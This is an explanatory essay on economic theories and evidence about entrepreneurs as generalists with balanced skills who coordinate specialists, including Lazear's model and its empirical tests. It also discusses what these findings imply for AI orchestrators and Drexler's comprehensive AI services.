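# Entrepreneurs and executives as generalist coordinators of specialists, and what they imply for AI services

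## What does coordinating specialists involve, and what does "generalist" mean?

Most of what people buy is made by specialists working together, each with deep competence in one field or task. A coordinator has to choose the specialists, divide the work among them, judge what they produce and fit it together. In a firm, this job usually falls to the founder or the chief executive. Economists have found that people in these positions tend to be generalists, meaning that they have usable competence in many fields and need not be the best in any.

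Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now build similar systems, in which one model splits up a task and passes the pieces to other models. If generalists coordinate specialists in human firms, must a general agent do the same for specialized AI services? Here, a "general agent" means a single system that pursues lasting, open-ended goals of its own across many domains. This is a much stronger requirement than the varied career that makes a founder a generalist.

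### Why specialists are productive, and costly to combine

Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* with the division of labor and argued that it is limited mainly by the size of the market, since a village cannot keep a full-time pin-maker busy. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, the economists Becker and Murphy (1992) agreed with Smith about the gain from specialization but thought that the cost of combining specialists usually limits it before the size of the market does.

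The gain from specializing comes from learning. In their model, making a good takes a very large number of tasks, and a team must do all of them. Workers start out identical, and each splits a fixed amount of time between learning the skills for her tasks and using them. Someone who works alone has to learn every skill and then uses each one only briefly. In a team of *n* workers, each does 1/*n* of the tasks, so she has *n* times as long for each task and uses what she learns for more hours. A full-time surgeon is better at surgery than a doctor who operates now and then, partly because she gets more practice and partly because she has more reason to study it.

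Becker and Murphy add several costs that grow as a team takes on more specialists. Without these costs, output per worker would keep rising with the size of the team until it included everyone in the market, which is Smith's limit. As the team grows, each member's share of the output shrinks, so each has more reason to shirk. Essential members can threaten to stop working unless they get a bigger share, which economists call hold-up. With more people doing separate tasks, there are also more chances for a message to get lost or for two pieces of work not to fit together. The size of these costs also depends on conditions such as whether workers trust each other and whether courts enforce contracts.

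Putting gain and cost together gives net output per worker, *y*:

*y* = *A·H*ᵞ*·n*ᶿ − *λ·n*ᵝ

Here *H* is general knowledge, and *γ* (gamma) is how strongly it raises output. *A* is the level of technology, and *θ* (theta) is how strongly time spent learning a task raises output. *λ* (lambda) is the level of coordination costs, and *β* (beta) is how fast they rise with team size. If *β* is larger than *θ*, costs eventually overtake gains as the team grows. The best team size is the one at which another specialist would add as much cost as output.

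For example, with the invented values *A·H*ᵞ = 10, *θ* = ½, and *λ* = *β* = 1, the equation becomes *y* = 10√*n* − *n*.

| Team size | Output per worker before coordination costs | Coordination cost per worker | Net output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 49 | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

(The formula gives even a person working alone a coordination cost of 1, which is a quirk.) Net output per worker peaks with a team of 25. At 100 workers, coordination costs cancel out everything gained from specialization. If coordination costs are halved, so that *λ* is one half, the best team size grows from 25 to 100, and net output per worker doubles from 25 to 50. In this example, better coordination reduces waste and also makes a much finer division of labor worthwhile.

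The paper supports its model only with examples and reasoning, and does not measure coordination costs. Its best examples are of specialists who duplicate each other. A large city has many pediatricians with much the same skills. If market size were what limited specialization, they would already have divided childhood diseases among themselves until each had a specialty of her own. They have not, plausibly because parents often do not know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several narrow experts to find out. Becker and Murphy similarly ask why Smith's pin factories did not merge and specialize further, though they admit that a defender of Smith could answer that the factories made different pins or served separate local markets. Still, it seems hard to deny that coordination costs are real and rise with the number of specialists, which is enough for the present question.

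In one of their examples, economists and lawyers who study the economics of law can coordinate with each other, or one person can take both degrees and avoid the need to coordinate. Many people take both, but far fewer health economists take a medical degree, because it costs so much more than a law degree. Breadth is thus a substitute for coordination between specialists, and people tend to acquire it when the extra training costs less.

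In Becker and Murphy's model, more general knowledge raises the return to specializing, so teams get larger and each member narrower. (In the numerical example, raising *A·H*ᵞ from 10 to 12 moves the best team size from 25 to 36.) They conclude that the jack-of-all-trades is less useful in an advanced economy than the specialist. This conclusion doesn't cover a generalist at the top, because the model has no one in that role. It includes the cost of coordination, but not who does the coordinating or what that person has to know. Becker and Murphy do mention entrepreneurs as coordinators, alongside the rules of a firm, contracts between firms, and market prices. Prices can bring together the makers of a pencil's wood, graphite and paint without any one person overseeing them all. So the need for coordination does not by itself establish a need for a coordinator, let alone one of a particular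 kind.

### The parts of the coordinator's job

In the draft *Entrepreneurship* (2003), the economist Edward Lazear described entrepreneurship as building teams and assembling resources. That description is right but brief, and building a house shows more of what a coordinator does.

Someone has to choose what to make, for example how big a house to build, for whom and at what price. Skill in carpentry doesn't settle this, because it depends on what somebody wants. The coordinator then has to find and judge the specialists. Most people who hire an electrician cannot tell good wiring from bad, so they rely on a little knowledge of wiring or on something else, such as a license, a reference or an inspection. The coordinator also has to divide the work by deciding where one trade's task ends and the next begins, and in what order they come. For example, the plumber has to finish before the plasterer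 closes the wall.

Conflicts turn up on nearly every site. Two trades want the same space behind a wall, or the roofer asks for more money with the roof half on, a simple case of hold-up. Someone has to settle these conflicts, and it helps if they can withhold payment. Combining the results is a separate job, since a window and its opening can each match their own drawings and still not fit together. Finally, someone has to be responsible for the outcome, so that if the roof leaks in the second winter, a person or company owes the family a repair.

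The founder of a small firm may choose the product, divide the work, hire specialists, combine and judge what they produce, settle conflicts, and answer for the outcome. On a building site, different people handle these tasks: the family chooses what to build, an architect divides much of the work on paper, a contractor hires the specialists and combines their work, an inspector judges it, and a court settles disputes the others could not. What a coordinator must be like therefore depends on the task. Judging specialists requires knowledge of their fields or a good test of their work. Choosing the product requires goals, which may be the coordinator's own or a client's. Settling conflicts and answering for the outcome depend heavily on authority, meaning the recognized right to decide, which a person can hold without knowing much. Coordinating also requires some knowledge of its own. Drexler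 (2019) notes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that knowing how to run a chemical plant overlaps only a little with knowing its chemistry or finance.

### Five things that "general" can mean

In this literature, "general" refers to at least five different properties, which are easy to confuse because human leaders often have several of them at once.

*Breadth of experience* is the number of different roles, firms or industries a person has worked in. An executive who has spent five years each at a railway, a bank and a food company has breadth, whether or not she was good at those jobs. A researcher can determine breadth from a résumé.

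*Skill balance* is how evenly a person's competence is spread over the skills that a task needs. A café owner who cooks decently, keeps decent books and gets on with customers is balanced, even if he has never worked anywhere else. Lazear's (2005) theory of entrepreneurs is about this property. It holds that entrepreneurs need to be competent in many skills but don't need to excel in any. Balance depends on the task, so the same café owner would be badly unbalanced as the founder of a drug company.

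*General ability* is a capacity that raises performance on many kinds of task, and psychologists measure it with tests. A twenty-two-year-old who does well on every kind of reasoning test may have a lot of it, even if she has not yet had a career or learned cooking or bookkeeping.

*General managerial skills* are management skills that keep their value when the manager moves to another firm or industry. A hospital manager who is good at budgeting and negotiating with suppliers could use those skills at an airline, but would have no use there for his knowledge of which surgeons work well together. The distinction between general and firm-specific skills goes back to Gary Becker's work of 1962. In a later paper, Lazear weakened this distinction by suggesting that all skills are general and that firms merely weight them differently. On this view, a "firm-specific" manager has a mix of ordinary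 skills that few other firms want.

These meanings are easily confused, as a well-known measure shows. In *Generalists versus Specialists*, Custódio, Ferreira and Matos (2012) wanted to measure the general managerial skills of chief executives of large American companies. Because skills are hard to observe, they counted each executive's past positions, firms and industries, noted whether he or she had been chief executive elsewhere or had worked for a conglomerate, and combined these five facts into a single "general ability index". The index is therefore meant to measure transferable skill, but it is calculated from breadth of experience, and its name suggests general ability. Custódio and colleagues treat talent as a rival explanation of their results and try to rule it out, but a reader who goes by the name could easily miss this distinction. The index also leaves out jobs at firms without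 publicly traded shares, so someone who had run four private companies in four industries could score as a specialist.

*Being a general agent* differs from the other four because it concerns what a person or system pursues, while they concern competence or the experience behind it. Any adult human is a general agent. A liver surgeon, for example, does highly specialized work, but she also raises children, saves for retirement, and may one day leave medicine to grow olives. She has lasting goals of her own and acts on them in every part of life. The same is true of every founder, executive and employee in the economists' data. Comparing human generalists with human specialists therefore cannot show whether the coordinator's job requires a general agent, because both groups are general agents.

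In AI systems, generality and autonomy don't always go together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on several scales, including generality (the range of tasks a system can do) and autonomy (how far it acts without outside direction). They give ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, a 3 for generality and a 2 for autonomy. Waymo's self-driving car gets a 2 for generality and a 4 for autonomy, and AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, gets a 1 and a 3. These scores are the researchers' judgments about systems that are now old, and any single score is debatable, but any reasonable scale would rate the chatbot as more general than AlphaGo and less autonomous than the car.

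Even a high score for autonomy would not make a system a general agent in the full sense, since a car that drives itself all day still goes where its passengers asked. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that the word "agent" still has no standard definition and that leading AI companies describe agents differently. OpenAI emphasizes that the system does tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own steps and use of tools. Neither description requires the system to have its own goals that outlast the task, so a product can fit both and still fall well short of being a general agent.

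### AI services

*AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on the web forum LessWrong, defines an AI service as an AI system that does a task with set limits on the result, the resources and the time. Translating a document is a typical case. The system may need very wide knowledge to do it well, but its work ends when the translation is done. Drexler, an engineer who wrote his report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls a task a service when it is done for a client, who may be a person or another program. Some services coordinate other services. The closest current equivalent is an orchestrator, an AI model that divides a task, calls other models or tools, and combines what they return. *Comprehensive AI services* is Drexler's name for a whole economy of services, including the service of developing new ones, that together supply general intelligence without one unified agent. In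 a talk, Effective Altruism's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that he chose "comprehensive" instead of "general" because people who say "artificial general intelligence" usually mean an agent.

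## Why would entrepreneurs need balanced skills?

Lazear proposed that founders differ from employees in how balanced their skills are, and he wrote down a small model to show why. He thought two familiar accounts of who founds firms were wrong. One is that the most able people become entrepreneurs, but then the owner of a small dry-cleaning shop would have to be more able than a highly paid executive who works for somebody else. The other is that entrepreneurs are people with no better option, which would place John D. Rockefeller and Bill Gates near the bottom in ability.

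### A choice between two incomes

In the simplest version of the model everyone has two skills, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each expressed as the income it would bring in a job. Specialists sell only their better skill, so the other one makes no difference to them:

specialist's income = max[*x*₁, *x*₂]

An entrepreneur needs both skills, and the weaker one sets the limit:

entrepreneur's income = *λ* min[*x*₁, *x*₂]

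Here *λ* is the market value of entrepreneurial talent. (It is unrelated to the *λ* for coordination costs in Becker and Murphy's equation.) A person founds a firm when the second income is higher than the first, that is, when the stronger skill is less than *λ* times the weaker one.

Lazear illustrates this with two people who both scored 1200 on the SAT, the American college admission test. One got 600 on the mathematical part and 600 on the verbal part, and the other got 800 and 400. Suppose the scores are incomes and *λ* is 1.5. The first person would earn 900 as a founder and 600 as a specialist, so she founds a firm. The second would earn 800 as a specialist but only 600 as a founder, because a founder's income is *λ* times the lower score, so he takes the job. He would found a firm only if *λ* were above 2. The table adds two more people.

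| Skills | Income as a specialist | Income as a founder (*λ* = 1.5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 600 | 600 | 900 | Founds a firm |
| 800 and 400 | 800 | 600 | Takes a job |
| 800 and 700 | 800 | 1,050 | Founds a firm |
| 300 and 300 | 300 | 450 | Founds a firm |

The person with 300 in each skill founds a firm, while the person with 800 in one and 400 in the other does not, despite being better at both. The theory therefore explains who chooses to found a firm. A founder in the model can be relatively good or relatively bad at everything, so the theory covers both the dry cleaner and Bill Gates.

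The model also has no separate coordinating skill. Lazear contrasts it with a 1978 model by the economist Robert Lucas, in which managerial talent is separate from a worker's talent. In Lazear's model, founders and employees use the same skills in different proportions. Anything else that makes someone a good founder, such as creativity, has to enter as a higher personal value of *λ*, and he says little about it because he cannot observe it.

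### How the market sets λ

The value of *λ* depends partly on technology. It is high where an owner can easily check other people's work and so spread her own skill over many employees, and low where checking is hard and she does better to do the work herself.

Who becomes an entrepreneur also depends on supply and demand. Lazear assumes for simplicity that an economy has a fixed number of firms and each needs one entrepreneur. If too few people want the role, its price, *λ*, rises, and the higher income attracts people whose skills are a little less even. The price stops rising once every firm has a founder. Such a price exists because nobody founds a firm at *λ* = 1 (the smaller of a person's two skills cannot exceed the larger), while everybody does at a high enough *λ*.

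Suppose, for example, that each of a person's two skills is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, independent of the other. The share of people who prefer to found a firm is then 1 − 1/*λ*. If the economy needs one worker in ten as a founder, *λ* settles at about 1.11, and founders are people whose better skill exceeds their weaker one by at most 11 percent. If it needs one in three, *λ* is 1.5 and the gap can be as large as 50 percent. How balanced a founder has to be depends on how many founders the economy needs, as well as on the work.

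### Adding a third skill

Suppose the business also needs a third skill, say managing staff, and the person with 600 in each of the first two skills has only 300 in this one. Her income as a founder falls to 1.5 × 300 = 450. She can still earn 600 as a specialist, so she no longer founds a firm.

Lazear proves a general version. If a product comes to require an additional skill that is independent of the others, so that a person's level in the old skills doesn't help predict her level in the new one, the supply of entrepreneurs at a given *λ* falls. People whose skills were too unbalanced to found a firm requiring two skills are still too unbalanced when it requires three, and the third skill rules out some people who had qualified. In the invented case above, the share of people willing to found a firm requiring *n* independent skills is (1 − 1/*λ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows.

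| Independent skills needed | Share willing to found at *λ* = 1.5 | *λ* at which one worker in ten founds a firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 1.11 |
| 3 | 11% | 1.46 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.87 |
| 5 | 1% | 2.28 |

The last column shows the same fact in terms of founders' pay. If the economy still needs its founders, their pay has to rise as products become more complex. Lazear therefore expects a larger earnings gap between a Silicon Valley founder and her employees than between a nineteenth-century farmer and his hired hands.

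The word "independent" matters because when the necessary skills tend to occur in the same people, requiring one more rules out few potential founders. He contrasts insurance with art. Someone who can follow a complicated insurance policy can probably also keep accounts, so there should be many small insurance agencies run by their owners. Artistic talent doesn't make business sense more likely, so most artists should need someone else to manage them. He left it to others to test predictions of this kind.

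### Could a founder buy the missing skill?

The person with 800 and 400 could hire someone who is good at what he is bad at, but Lazear argues that founders must know enough about each field to judge the applicants.

In the full version of the model he writes this reply into the production function:

output = *Q*(min[*y*₁, *y*₂]) × *f*(*Y*₁, *Y*₂)

The small *y*'s are the founder's own skills and the capital *Y*'s are the amounts of each skill that she hires. She can hire as much as she can pay for, but her weaker skill still scales everything the employees produce. A founder who writes badly therefore gets less out of twenty excellent writers, and out of her engineers too. He derives the two incomes above from this function, with some assumptions about symmetry and returns to scale. He adds that the exact minimum is a convenience, and that any process in which a founder's skills complement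 each other would work. But the theory needs some such complementarity, and he assumes it without modeling how founders hire. Nearly everything distinctive in the theory follows from that assumption.

This result depends on the assumption that founders can't buy judgement. Suppose the person with skills of 800 and 400 can pay an adviser who judges work in the weaker field as well as someone with a skill of 800 would. As a founder he then earns 1.5 × 800 = 1,200, less the adviser's fee, so he founds a firm if the fee is below 400. If the adviser's judgement only matches a skill of 600, he earns 900 less the fee, and he is better off in his job if the fee is above 100. Similarly, the woman with skills of 600, 600 and 300 founds her firm if she can bring her third field up to 600 for less than 300.

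In general, the adviser's skill replaces the founder's weakest skill in the minimum, and the fee is subtracted from the result. If perfect judgement were free in every field, the minimum would no longer limit anyone's earnings, and balanced skills would have no value. Everyone could then earn *λ* times their best skill by founding a firm, so everyone would want to, and competition would push *λ* down toward 1. Anything that still distinguished founders would come from outside the model, such as an idea, capital, or a willingness to answer for losses.

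A defender of the assumption can answer that somebody must judge the adviser, and a founder who cannot tell a good engineer from a bad one may not be able to tell a good judge of engineers from a bad one either. This problem is serious when good and bad work look alike for years, as they can with a building's foundations. It is much smaller when a credential such as an electrician's license can stand in for knowledge of the field. An adviser with many clients also has a reputation to protect, and a founder can check that reputation without learning any engineering.

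Helsley and Strange (2008), in *Entrepreneurs and Cities*, point out that Lazear's remarks can be read in two ways. A founder may need her skills to evaluate specialists before she hires them, or to manage them afterwards by telling them what to do, showing them how, or sending them to the right colleague. An outside adviser can more easily take over the evaluation, which happens once, than the daily management.

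Helsley and Strange model how a founder manages specialists. In their model, a project consists of several tasks, each needing a particular kind of specialist. No specialist in town fits a task exactly, so the founder has to adapt what even the best match offers. This takes longer when the fit is worse or the founder is weaker at that task, and the slowest task delays the whole project. Balanced skills help because she can't know beforehand which task will cause problems. But a bigger city has more specialists, so the fits are closer and she has less adapting to do.

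Their formula for two tasks gives different expected times for two founders with the same total ability if one divides it equally between the tasks and the other has three times as much for the first as for the second. In the same town, the lopsided founder expects to need 56 percent more time than the balanced one. She expects to finish as fast if her town has 14 kinds of specialist and the balanced founder's has 9. Enough kinds of specialist can thus make up for a coordinator's lack of ability in one task, even when the coordinator's job is managing those specialists.

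Bublitz, Fritsch and Wyrwich (2013), in *Balanced Skills and the City*, looked for this substitution using interviews with 1,105 German founders. They counted the professional fields in which each founder had worked and measured the years between the firm's first sales and its first employee. For founders with experience in one field, being in a city was associated with a wait about a year shorter. The difference was half a year for those with five fields, and indistinguishable from zero for those with very many fields or none. The result for founders with no experience in any field may mean that a founder needs some competence of her own before the market can supply the rest.

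But the time to a first hire is an odd measure of success. Bublitz and colleagues acknowledge that a founder with gaps in her skills may hire early in a city because she needs help and can find it there. She would still be using other people's skills in place of her own, but the early hire would not show that the firm did better as a result.

*Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur* (Anderson and McKenzie, 2022) reports an experiment in Nigeria that randomly assigned small firms lacking finance and marketing skills to one of four kinds of help. Some founders got training, which according to VoxDev's *Specialised hiring and entrepreneurial success* meant 25 hours online and 12 days in a classroom, at about $2,000 per firm. Others got 88 hours of personal consulting, at $4,000. The program linked the rest to either a worker with the missing skill or an outside professional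 who did the task. Both ways of bringing in a specialist improved business practices more than training the founder did, and they matched consulting at half the cost.

A strict reading of the minimum rules out this result, because a specialist cannot help much while the founder herself remains weak in the field. But the result does not disprove the assumption. The program did some of the finding and matching, which is part of the job for which founders supposedly need broad knowledge. Finance and marketing are also standard services with many suppliers. And two weeks in a classroom may be a poor way to teach a skill, so a founder who already had it might have done better than either group.

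### Which skills should a future founder learn?

The model also predicts which skills people will choose to acquire. Someone who plans to be a specialist has a reason to improve only the skill she will sell. A future founder gains nothing from improving her stronger skill until the weaker one has caught up.

If *λ* is 1.5, someone with skills of 700 and 500 would earn 750 as a founder and 700 in a job. Suppose she has time to add 100 points to one skill. Adding them to the stronger skill would let her earn 800 in a job but leave her income as a founder at 750. Adding them to the weaker one would raise her income as a founder to 900. Once both skills reach 700, she has to raise them together to earn more as a founder. Lazear therefore expects future founders to prepare more broadly than other people on average, by taking varied courses and by moving between finance, personnel, management and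 other work.

The "on average" is necessary because a founder with a single weak spot may study only that subject, which makes her transcript look like a specialist's. In an earlier version of the paper, Lazear uses this to explain why founders who had taken more entrepreneurship classes did not earn more. They may have taken the classes because they were weak at entrepreneurship, and stayed somewhat weak. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because both varied and narrow transcripts can fit it.

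### What Stanford's business graduates did

Lazear begins his evidence with a 2002 survey of American households. Among about 2,400 people who ran their own incorporated businesses, a third were executives, managers or administrators, while engineers, mathematicians and computer scientists together made up about 2 percent. This is weak evidence because, as Lazear recognizes, running a company makes someone a manager whatever their previous job. The 2 percent figure also means little without knowing how common these specialists were in the workforce.

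His main evidence is a 1997 survey by Stanford's business school of its alumni. About 5,000 replied, a response rate of 40 percent. They listed every employer they had had, including themselves, with up to five roles at each. Lazear counted respondents as founders if they described themselves as among those who initially started the business. About a quarter had founded a business at least once, but only 6.6 percent of the roughly 27,000 job spells (periods with one employer) were entrepreneurial.

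He then counted how many roles each person had held before each spell began. Of the spells that followed fewer than three roles, 3 percent were entrepreneurial, compared with 10 percent of those that followed 3 to 16 roles and 29 percent of those that followed more than 16.

The contrast between 3 and 29 percent overstates the case, because people with more than 16 roles behind them have mostly been working for a long time, and older hands found more firms anyway. Lazear also compared people at similar stages of their careers:

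| Years of experience | Entrepreneurial spells, people with the median number of prior roles or fewer | Entrepreneurial spells, people with more than the median |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 4 to 8 | 3.4% | 7.3% |
| 9 to 13 | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| 14 to 19 | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| 20 to 29 | 10.2% | 13.8% |
| 30 or more | 14.5% | 18.7% |

The gap remains at every career stage. Early on, people who have held more roles are about twice as likely to be founders. The ratio is smaller later, and between 14 and 19 years of experience the difference could be due to chance.

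Founders might also report more roles because founding a firm involves taking on many of them. They listed an average of 2.4 roles for the firms they founded, compared with 1.2 for other jobs. When Lazear counted each firm a person had founded as a single role, the association between a person's total number of roles and ever starting a business fell by about half but remained clear.

He also asked whether varied careers come from a fixed trait, such as a natural range of talents. If so, the roles people took after a given job should predict whether they founded a firm in that job about as well as the roles they took before it. But later roles had less than a quarter of the weight of earlier ones. This suggests that people learn something useful from varied work, though he notes that founding a firm can also change how many roles a person later takes on.

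In the earlier version, Lazear put the number of previous roles and the number of previous employers into the same regression. People who had held more roles were more likely to be founders, but among people with the same number of roles, those who had worked for more employers were less likely to be. He suspects that people who change employers often are less able. Whatever the reason, these founders got their variety largely by doing different things within a firm, so a measure of breadth that adds firms and roles together would blur the pattern. Lazear's own count of roles has a similar weakness, because someone who has been a finance manager three times has had three roles but may have only one skill.

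Lazear could match careers to transcripts for almost 2,000 of the more recent graduates. He scored how lopsided each student's courses were by subtracting the average number of courses per field from the number in the student's most frequent field. In an example from Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Edward Lazear* (2005), a specialized student takes eight finance classes and an average of three in each of four other areas, which would give a score of 4. Founders averaged 2.36 and everyone else 2.51. The difference is statistically significant but small, and each extra point lowers the chance of ever starting a business by about two percentage points. In the earlier version of the paper, the difference was no longer significant once Lazear controlled for the number of entrepreneurship classes a student chose.

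The theory is about what people are good at, whereas courses record what students chose to study. Grades are the most direct measure of skill balance in the data, but they give the least clear result. In the earlier version, Lazear compared each student's best field with her worst and found that founders' grades were slightly more even, with a gap of 1.46 points against 1.52 for non-founders. A difference that small could easily be chance, and he called the combined support from courses and grades weak. Grades may be a poor test here, because everyone who finishes a Stanford MBA is at least fairly competent in all the fields, which leaves little imbalance to find.

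The survey has other limits. Its "specialists" are everyone who was not a founder at the time, including chief executives of companies that other people had started. He found that varied roles predict becoming a senior manager as well. Most alumni did not answer, and the questionnaire emphasized starting businesses, so it may have appealed most to people who had started one.

The deeper problem is selection, since founders may have differed from other people from the start. Someone who is easily bored may both collect roles and start a company. Lazear answers that such a person would be drawn to founding only if the founder's job were varied, as he claims it is. But a varied job can attract people who like variety without rewarding people who are good at many things, and only such a reward would support his model. Telling attraction from reward takes a different kind of data, which later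 researchers looked for.

The Stanford records also don't show that balanced founders build better firms. When Lazear tried to predict the highest income each of 234 founders had ever earned, neither the spread of their courses nor the evenness of their grades helped. Only their year of graduation did, because older graduates had had longer to build a valuable business.

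## Do varied skills cause people to found firms, or to succeed at it?

Lazear's Stanford data don't show whether varied roles teach people something founders need, or whether the same people are drawn to both varied roles and founding companies. This matters to someone who hopes to start a company later, because taking varied roles on purpose only helps if they teach something useful.

Evidence about who founds firms also doesn't show who should found them. People may be eager to start firms they would run badly, or may prefer a salary even though they would run a firm very well.

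### Who starts a business?

The basic pattern also appears outside Stanford. In *Skill Balance and Entrepreneurship Evidence from Online Career Histories*, Chen and Thompson (2016) used career histories from a professional networking site to match founders with people who had comparable jobs and employers. Varied careers still predicted founding. This makes it less likely that the pattern exists only because certain workplaces produce both varied résumés and founders, but the founders may still have differed from their matches in other ways.

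One way to deal with such differences is to follow people over time and compare each person only with themselves. This removes the effect of anything constant about a person, such as inborn talent or a restless temperament. Silva (2006), in *The Jack-of-All-Trades Entrepreneur*, did this with a survey of Italian households that recorded about 5,200 job spells. In roughly a fifth of these, the person was an entrepreneur, meaning self-employed or a managing partner in a firm. Comparing different people, Silva found that each additional role someone had held was associated with a 2.5 percentage point higher chance that their next spell was entrepreneurial. This association disappeared when Silva compared people only with themselves.

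The second estimate was −0.9 percentage points with a standard error of 1.2, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 1.5. That rules out an effect as large as the simple comparison suggested, but the theory could still be right about a smaller one. The measure of varied skills is also crude, because the average person in the survey had held fewer than two roles before the spell in question, and moving from one role to another may add very little to a person's range of skills.

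Silva then ran a regression with both the number of roles a person had held so far and the number they held over their whole career. Only the career total predicted entrepreneurship. This suggests that some people are versatile all along, and that their versatility shows in later roles as much as in earlier ones. At Stanford, by contrast, Lazear had found that earlier roles mattered far more. But Silva's career total includes roles that people took on while running their own businesses. Founders tend to fill several roles in their own firms, so part of the Italian result may be an effect of founding a firm.

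Silva's result is compatible with most of Lazear's theory. The method removes the effect of everything constant about a person, including any innate balance of talents, so it can test whether acquiring breadth makes someone a founder but not whether being balanced does. Silva concludes that being a jack-of-all-trades matters, if at all, as an innate ability, and Lazear's model works just as well with innate skills as with learned ones. The result does weaken Lazear's further claim that future founders gain by preparing broadly.

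To test innate balance, researchers need to measure it before careers begin. Aldén, Hammarstedt and Neuman (2017), in *All about balance?*, used scores from Swedish military enlistment tests. People with more even scores were more likely to be self-employed later. Because they took the tests early, it is hard to argue that running a business had balanced their abilities, or that they had evened out their scores to prepare for one. Abilities at eighteen still depend partly on upbringing, though, and families that raise children with balanced abilities may also be more likely to own a business, which could itself lead those children into self-employment.

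American data conflict with the Swedish result. *If you are so smart, why aren't you an entrepreneur?* (Hartog, van Praag and van der Sluis, 2009) used a national survey that tested people when they were between 15 and 23 and then followed them for two decades. It measured balance across five abilities: verbal, mathematical, technical, clerical and social. Balance did not predict entrepreneurship in an analysis of all spells, of whether a person had ever been an entrepreneur, or of moves out of a job. The conflict may come from how the studies measured ability. The American study, for instance, measured social ability by how shy people remembered being at age six.

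Neither study shows whether skills that people pick up later can turn them into founders. The ideal test would give randomly chosen workers broader careers than they had planned. Syme and Mueller (2022), in *Does skill balancing prepare for entrepreneurship?*, come closest by looking at people who were forced to change jobs. Suppose an accountant loses her job and ends up in one that involves sales. She now has a broader set of skills, but she didn't acquire it because she wanted to own a company. Syme and Mueller find that broadening forced on people in this way also raises the probability that they found a firm.

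This is the best evidence that acquired breadth has an effect, and it conflicts with Silva's reading. It is weaker than an experiment because only the loss of the old job is outside the worker's control. The accountant had some say in what she did next, and someone open to sales may also be open to self-employment. Losing a job can also push people into self-employment when they can't find another good employer, so a convincing comparison has to be between displaced workers whose skills broadened and those whose skills didn't.

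Selection can also hide an effect of balanced skills. In *Risk, balanced skills and entrepreneurship*, Hsieh, Parker and van Praag (2016) argue that cautious people build balanced skills, perhaps because these keep more options open. If caution also discourages people from starting a business, many people with balanced skills will stay in their jobs out of caution. A study that doesn't account for attitudes to risk will then understate how much balanced skills encourage people to start businesses. The paper illustrates this with data on Dutch university graduates.

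### A taste for variety

In *Entrepreneurs*, Åstebro and Thompson (2009) propose, as a rival to Lazear's theory, that easily bored people both change jobs and found firms. On their account, people give up income for a varied career because they enjoy the variety, rather than as an investment in training.

They write down a model in which a founder's income depends on the average of her skills instead of on the weakest one. A strong skill can then make up for a weak one, and balance has no special value in production. People also get some pleasure from variety, which they can have either by founding a firm or by switching between kinds of work. Applied to two of the people from Lazear's example, the two models give these incomes:

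| Skills | Income in a job | Income as a founder, Lazear (*λ* = 1.5) | Income as a founder, taste for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 600 | 600 | 900 | 600 |
| 800 and 400 | 800 | 600 | 600 |

In the last column, the person with even skills loses nothing by founding a firm, so he will found one if he likes variety even slightly. The person with 800 and 400 gives up 200, so he founds a firm only if variety is worth more than that to him. Balanced people therefore found more firms in this model too, because they give up less for variety, so the Swedish finding about who becomes self-employed fits both theories.

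Earnings can help distinguish the two theories. Both people in the table have an average skill of 600, but if both found firms, the balanced one earns 300 more in Lazear's model and the same in the other. The predictions also differ for varied careers. If varied work is an investment, founders who have done more of it should earn more. If people do it for pleasure, those who have done more of it should earn less, whether they work for themselves or for somebody else.

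Åstebro and Thompson tested the second prediction with a survey of 830 independent inventors in Canada and 300 other Canadians. As both theories predict, people with varied careers were more likely to have run a business. After adjusting for age, schooling, experience and family background, those who had worked in six or more occupational fields were 22 percentage points more likely to have owned one than those who had worked in only one field.

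But they also had lower incomes. The typical household in the sample earned between $70,000 and $100,000. Among people who had been self-employed, those with six or more fields had household incomes about $16,000 lower than those with one field. Those with six or more industries had about $5,000 less, which could be chance. Among people who had never been self-employed, income was related to the number of industries rather than fields, and those who had worked in six or more industries had about $26,000 less.

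These large differences count against the view that a varied career is a good investment. However, they come from a single survey, and a quarter of the sample did not report an income. The reported incomes are for whole households, so they include any spouse's earnings. The biggest problem is that the survey didn't record when things happened. Someone whose business fails, or who keeps losing jobs, will work in many fields and have a low income without particularly liking variety.

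Åstebro and Thompson considered whether less able people both drift between jobs and earn less. If so, people who had been self-employed when the survey data didn't predict it should also have tended to earn less than the data predicted, but there was no sign of this. They also tried to measure taste for variety more directly, but had to use attitudes to risk and resilience to setbacks as proxies. Risk-averse people were less likely to have had varied careers, as expected. This is in some tension with the idea that caution leads people to balance their skills. Risk-averse people were also less likely to have high incomes, which is odd if they chose money over variety.

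Other researchers have found signs of both motives. Sorgner and Fritsch (2013) report that a taste for varied skills and the prospect of high earnings both partly guide future entrepreneurs' choice of first occupation. Oberschachtsiek (2009), in *What makes a 'jack-of-all-trades'?*, finds that desire and competence are both associated with varied experience, but that competence is the main factor, particularly for men. Both explanations can be true, since a person may enjoy varied work partly because she is good at it.

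### Do balanced people earn more when they work for themselves?

The American survey allows a better test of earnings because 942 of its respondents had been both entrepreneurs and employees, so Hartog and colleagues could compare what the same person earned in each role. They estimate that people who score one standard deviation higher on general ability, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth, earn about 11 percent more as employees and about 14 percent more when they work for themselves. The return to general ability is thus about 30 percent higher in entrepreneurship, and it remains so when the comparison uses only changes within each person's career.

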